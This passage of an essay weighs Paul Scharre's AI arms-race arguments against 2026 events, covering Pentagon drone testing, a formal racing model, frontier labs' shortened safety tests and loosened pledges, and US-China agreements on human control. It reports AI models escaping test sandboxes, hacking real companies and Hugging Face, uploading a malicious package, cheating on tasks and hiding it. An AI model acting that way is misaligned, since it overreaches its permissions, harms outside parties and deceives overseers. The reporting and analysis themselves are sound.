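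This looks much more like a traditional arms race than anything in the AI budget does. AI can also contribute to an arms race this way without anyone spending much on AI, and Scharre's calculation would not count that contribution.

### Is the Pentagon cutting corners on testing?

Scharre's worry about testing did not depend on the answer to the spending question, and in 2021 he was cautiously hopeful about the Pentagon. A national commission on AI had just concluded that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed" (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). That May the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered a new testing framework that included real-time monitoring of systems, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. Scharre called these "important and valuable steps". He also wanted the Pentagon to spend visibly on testing, because spending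 would do more to persuade a rival than a statement of principles.

The officials who presented the 2027 budget talked mostly about pace. Whitney said drones and the defences against them were now evolving "in a timeframe of weeks, not the typical years". Hurst said the Autonomous Warfare Group was with companies "live, right now", testing different systems and giving feedback.

That could be good or bad for safety. Constant trials with real users find faults that a laboratory would miss, and user feedback was part of what Hicks had asked for. But a drone whose software changes every few weeks can't go through months of independent tests before each new version. Hurst was describing tests by developers, who are trying to make a system work and are likely to test it differently from people whose job is to find out how it fails.

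Scharre gave 80,000 Hours a reason to be careful with the example of Ukraine. An army already at war can test a system against its actual enemy and get good data, while an army at peace has to guess what its enemy will do, so he thought it should expect its AI to perform worse in war than in trials. The Ukrainians can therefore update a drone every few weeks and quickly learn whether the update was a mistake. If the Americans copied that speed, they would not have the same feedback.

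The budget shows little of the visible spending on testing that Scharre recommended. MeriTalk's breakdown has headline figures for AI, drones and cyber security, but none for testing AI. This is weak evidence, because the money may be inside the larger programmes. In the same breakdown, the Army's science and technology funding falls from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion while its total budget rises by almost a quarter.

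A little evidence suggests that the department is not rushing headlong. When the reconciliation bill ran into trouble, Hurst said that the department had to decide what needed money in 2027 and what could wait until 2028, and that some technologies needed more research first. The manager of the V-22 Osprey had blamed a funding deadline for the missing tests. Reconciliation funding might even have reduced that pressure, because it would have given the Group's managers longer to spend the money.

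The Pentagon has set other deadlines, however. At the end of September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed services. The Pentagon intends to establish it in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Its start-up money was supposed to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). Two months after the announcement, officials issued a memo with near-term deadlines for the command anyway (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

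The budget documents contain no case of the mechanism Scharre describes, in which people skip a test because they fear a rival and the system then fails. A new headquarters with firm dates and uncertain funding might be tempted to save time on tests, but those conditions are not evidence that it has.

### Are people still in control?

Scharre also warned that an arms race in speed would push people out of military decisions. American officers often say they want a human "in the loop", approving each attack. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that this is "not actually official US policy". He thought officers said it out of a healthy scepticism about AI, and that battlefield results would decide whether it lasted.

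He had heard similar caution from current and former Chinese officers, who wanted to adopt AI but also to supervise it. Some spoke of keeping humans "above the loop". This didn't match what people in Washington sometimes told him, which was that China would automate more readily because an authoritarian government doesn't trust its own soldiers. If both militaries are this cautious, the pressure to automate is weaker than his 2021 article suggests, though each would still have to believe that the other is cautious.

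The drone budget matters more here than it did in the spending test. An army with 10,000 remotely controlled drones needs about 10,000 people to fly them. Pilots take time to train, while software costs almost nothing to copy. An army that buys drones in huge numbers therefore has a strong reason to let one person launch a hundred that then operate on their own, even if it faces no rival that reacts faster.

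In December 2025 Scharre expected only isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years. The Pentagon's plans for 2027 suggest that it wants to move faster, but plans and a new command don't show that it has fielded the weapons. Scharre had also always said that the hard part was getting armies to change how they fight.

Governments have made more progress on nuclear weapons. According to Scharre, the United States and China agreed during the Biden administration that humans should keep control over decisions to use them. The Pentagon had already adopted this policy in its Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France have made similar statements. Scharre would like Russia to join them.

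To explain why it matters, Scharre told the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew the system might not work, and he thought it made no sense for the United States to start a war with only five missiles. Ground radars had also detected nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for the flash of a launch.

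A modern AI model might reason its way to the same answer. Scharre objected that nobody could know how reliably it would do so, because there is no data from real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test it on. He preferred to have an AI system argue that an alarm is false, and to let people decide.

The agreement between Biden and Xi is the best evidence for Scharre's 2019 claim that rivals could still accept some limits on military AI. It is also an easy case, because neither government has an obvious reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war, so each gave up very little. There is also no good way to verify compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no country will let a rival examine the software that runs its nuclear forces. Scharre argued that verification matters less when a country would follow the rule regardless of what others do, as the United States does with its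 ban on biological weapons. That reasoning is much harder to apply to conventional drones, because an army that keeps humans in control may lose to one that does not.

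## Did competition lead AI companies and governments to cut corners on safety?

Competition very probably led AI companies to spend less time on safety tests and to weaken their promises to stop. The evidence about governments is more mixed. The Trump administration cited the race with China as a reason to remove safety rules in 2025, but in 2026 it began checking new models before release.

Scharre's two articles are mostly about states and their armed forces, and he discusses companies only as a comparison. But from 2023, the fastest competition in AI was between frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They release new models every few months and can try a rival's model on the day it appears. If racing makes people skip tests, it should happen at these labs first.

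### What a simple model predicts

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a well-known formal model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its progress is its capability minus its safety. The team with the most progress wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster.

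In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the team behind can win only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the leader's lead in capability. Its willingness to do so depends on its enmity, which runs from 0 (it doesn't mind the other team winning) to 1 (it thinks that would be as bad as a disaster). If the leader's safety is *s*, the team behind can expect a payoff of *s* − lead from undercutting and *s* × (1 − enmity) from letting the leader win. These are equal when *s* is the lead divided by the enmity, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the team behind a reason to undercut it.

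With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, just as it would if its lead really were 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

This is close to what Scharre described in 2019. But in the model, the danger also generally increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because teams that discover they are almost even have more reason to gamble. This result is awkward for Scharre, since it implies that correcting officials' beliefs about China would help only if they had been overrating China.

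The model ignores lawsuits, and customers who don't want a faulty product. Those pressures might make companies behave better than it predicts.

### Less time to test

OpenAI provides the best-documented case. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*). OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. The company replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

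The following April, Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that some testers had been getting only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and was satisfied with the balance between speed and thoroughness.

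The shorter schedules are well documented, but the reason for them is partly inferred. Criddle's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference, and a lawsuit filed in 2025 alleges that the company moved the launch forward to beat Google. OpenAI might have hurried anyway to please its customers and investors. Still, this is better evidence than Scharre had in 2019 or 2021, because people involved named rivals as the cause.

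Neither report links a shortened test to a disaster. Automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks, so the number of days spent testing is only a rough guide to how much a company has checked. But automated tests find only the problems somebody thought to look for, and those are unlikely to include a danger that testers take two months to discover.

Chinese companies may test even less. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter restrictions on them, so it had an incentive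 to choose unflattering numbers. Still, the pattern fits the formal model, in which the team that is behind has to give up more safety to win.

### Promises with exit clauses

Frontier labs had no published safety frameworks when Scharre wrote his articles. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish their own. These documents describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and list the safeguards the company will need if a model has them. Outside evaluators also began to test models before release. One of them, METR, complained in 2025 that it had been given relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model, but it found that the model cheated on some tasks.

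Safety work grew along with competition, which is not what a simple race to the bottom would produce. However, the frameworks allow companies to change their commitments in response to rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision, on the reasoning that its own model would add little to the danger if another developer's was already released.

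That reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival would, however, slow the decline in safety standards.

In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge in its original policy to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

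Anthropic's decision to give up a safety promise is the clearest documented case of rivalry weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself named competition as a reason. It also complained that governments had been slow to act and that tests for dangerous abilities gave less clear answers than it had hoped. Giving up the promise is different from skipping a test, and Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk in exchange.

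Two months later, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. The model could find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help, and the company wanted the partners to be able to repair their software first. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times their monthly average of security bugs in one month. This does not look like a race to the bottom, since holding back a release costs a company money, even if it does not slow down the development of the next model.

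### Models that broke into real networks

In 2019, Scharre gave the example of a government deploying an AI hacking tool too soon. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into computer systems they were not meant to access, but the models belonged to companies and the break-ins happened during tests.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models got into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where any programmer could have downloaded it.

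Anthropic blamed both the faulty set-up and the models' behavior. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

Haste makes a company more likely to leave a test environment connected to the internet, but so does carelessness. Anthropic gave misconfiguration as the cause of these incidents, not haste. They would count as evidence for Scharre only if someone showed that Anthropic had skipped a check on the connection to meet a deadline it had set because of a rival. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). That makes one engineer's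 bad luck a less likely explanation. All three companies could have been rushing, or they could all have been new to testing software this capable.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they hid what they were doing.

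These incidents complicate Scharre's remedy of more testing, which was based on the assumption that the danger began with deployment. In these cases the models caused harm during testing, and longer tests on the same faulty equipment would have given them more time to do so.

### Nine hours in September

The heads of the leading labs asked for a slowdown partly because of the Hugging Face hack. Another reason was that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*).

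On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of their best models. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman had also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

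If these men meant what they said, they were admitting that they were developing AI faster than they thought safe, which is what Scharre's argument predicts. In the Council on Foreign Relations piece, Connor Martin compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also said the stock market gives them a strong incentive to carry on. AI stocks fell in the week after the announcements.

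David Sacks, a former Trump official, was unconvinced. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know their call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in the lead. The challenge is fair, because asking for everyone to slow down is easy, and the four men had not agreed on how much of a slowdown was enough or who would check. But Sacks's test is too strict, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first.

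Amodei wrote that, under his proposal, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed down more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. In May, Anthropic had estimated that lead at "at least several months". On that estimate, American companies acting alone could bring about a delay of some months at most.

### What the US government did

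President Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. It did not stop anyone from releasing a model, so the repeal mainly reduced the information officials received.

That July the White House declared in an action plan called *Winning the Race* that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a 2026 paper by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, collects examples of officials using that race as a reason to accept risk. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Defense Secretary Hegseth, ordering the use of AI in various military systems, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".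 Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

Hegseth's sentence illustrates Scharre's argument very well. Hegseth acknowledged the risks and decided that losing would be worse, whereas Scharre had criticised Michael Griffin for ignoring them.

The plan's instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal framework for managing AI risks had much more to do with domestic politics than with fear of China. The plan also called for research into making AI systems easier to understand and control, and for government tests of advanced models for national security risks. Scharre had asked for safety research of this kind in 2019.

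In 2026 the administration changed direction. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order said it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the result amounted to one.

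These actions suggest that the government sometimes puts other goals ahead of speed. Rivalry may have encouraged them, since export controls exist to keep technology out of foreign hands, and a model that nobody can buy is harder for China to copy or misuse. Scharre doesn't consider in either article that a state might slow its own companies down because it fears a rival. But 30 days is short compared with the two months that GPT-4's testers needed to find some of its dangers. It is also hard to judge how good the government's tests are, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

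### Did the talk create the race?

Scharre warned that talk of an arms race could become self-fulfilling, and Arbel and Tokson think it has. In their view, calling AI competition a "race" in effect creates a security dilemma.

In the United States, talk of an AI arms race clearly had some effect on policy, or at least on how people defended it. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle" developers with European-style rules. Lobbyists used China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. But companies that dislike regulation would have opposed it anyway, and the argument didn't always work. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban.

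There is much less evidence that American talk created China's effort. China set its goal of leading the world in AI in 2017, before most of this rhetoric. Chinese developers seem to have reacted more to what Americans built than to what they said. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but Arbel and Tokson point out that the release proved the approach could work. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. When Mythos Preview appeared, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Reactions like these are how a security dilemma works, and they would have happened even if every American official had avoided the word "race".

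The rivalry did not stop the US and Chinese governments from talking, either. In May 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) listed the channel among several useful steps at a meeting with no major breakthroughs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

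Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected the idea of worldwide rules.

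The main result on AI was an agreement that humans should stay involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced it on television the next day. The agreement seems to go beyond the Biden–Xi agreement on nuclear weapons. But Bessent described it inconsistently, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would rule out a drone that chooses its own target, while the second might allow thousands of them once a general had approved the operation.

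Bessent also insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs had to keep their lead. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

### Is "race" the wrong word?

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, thinks the word "race" misleads governments about what they are competing for. In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he argued that there is no single finish line. American companies have the best models and about 70% of the world's computing power for AI, compared with around 10% for Chinese companies. China could still lead in selling cheaper models abroad and in putting AI into robots and factories. Kahl expects each country to end up ahead in different areas, and he wants Washington to plan for a long competition while working with Beijing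 on shared dangers.

Arbel and Tokson go further and doubt that a lead is worth much. Ideas in AI leak through published papers, employees who change jobs, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). An American company that speeds up may therefore just speed up its Chinese rivals too. They concede that some leads, such as the one in stealth aircraft, last for decades, but those depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. They would rather the United States try to make the most reliable AI and weigh the costs and benefits of regulating it, as it does for medicines and cars.

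In its May paper, Anthropic agrees that "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, but concludes that America has to stay ahead. It argues that computing power matters most and is much harder to copy than an idea, and that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its export controls and stopped distillation. That lead would keep the most powerful models away from a government that uses AI for repression. Anthropic also argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without prudent checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

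The formal model supports part of each case. A bigger lead allows the leader to be more careful, as Anthropic says. Less enmity has the same effect, and a campaign to hold China back is likely to increase enmity. Anthropic's argument also assumes that an American company would use its lead to improve safety. But when OpenAI cut its testing time, its nearest competitors were in California, and a two-year lead over China would not reduce competition from them.
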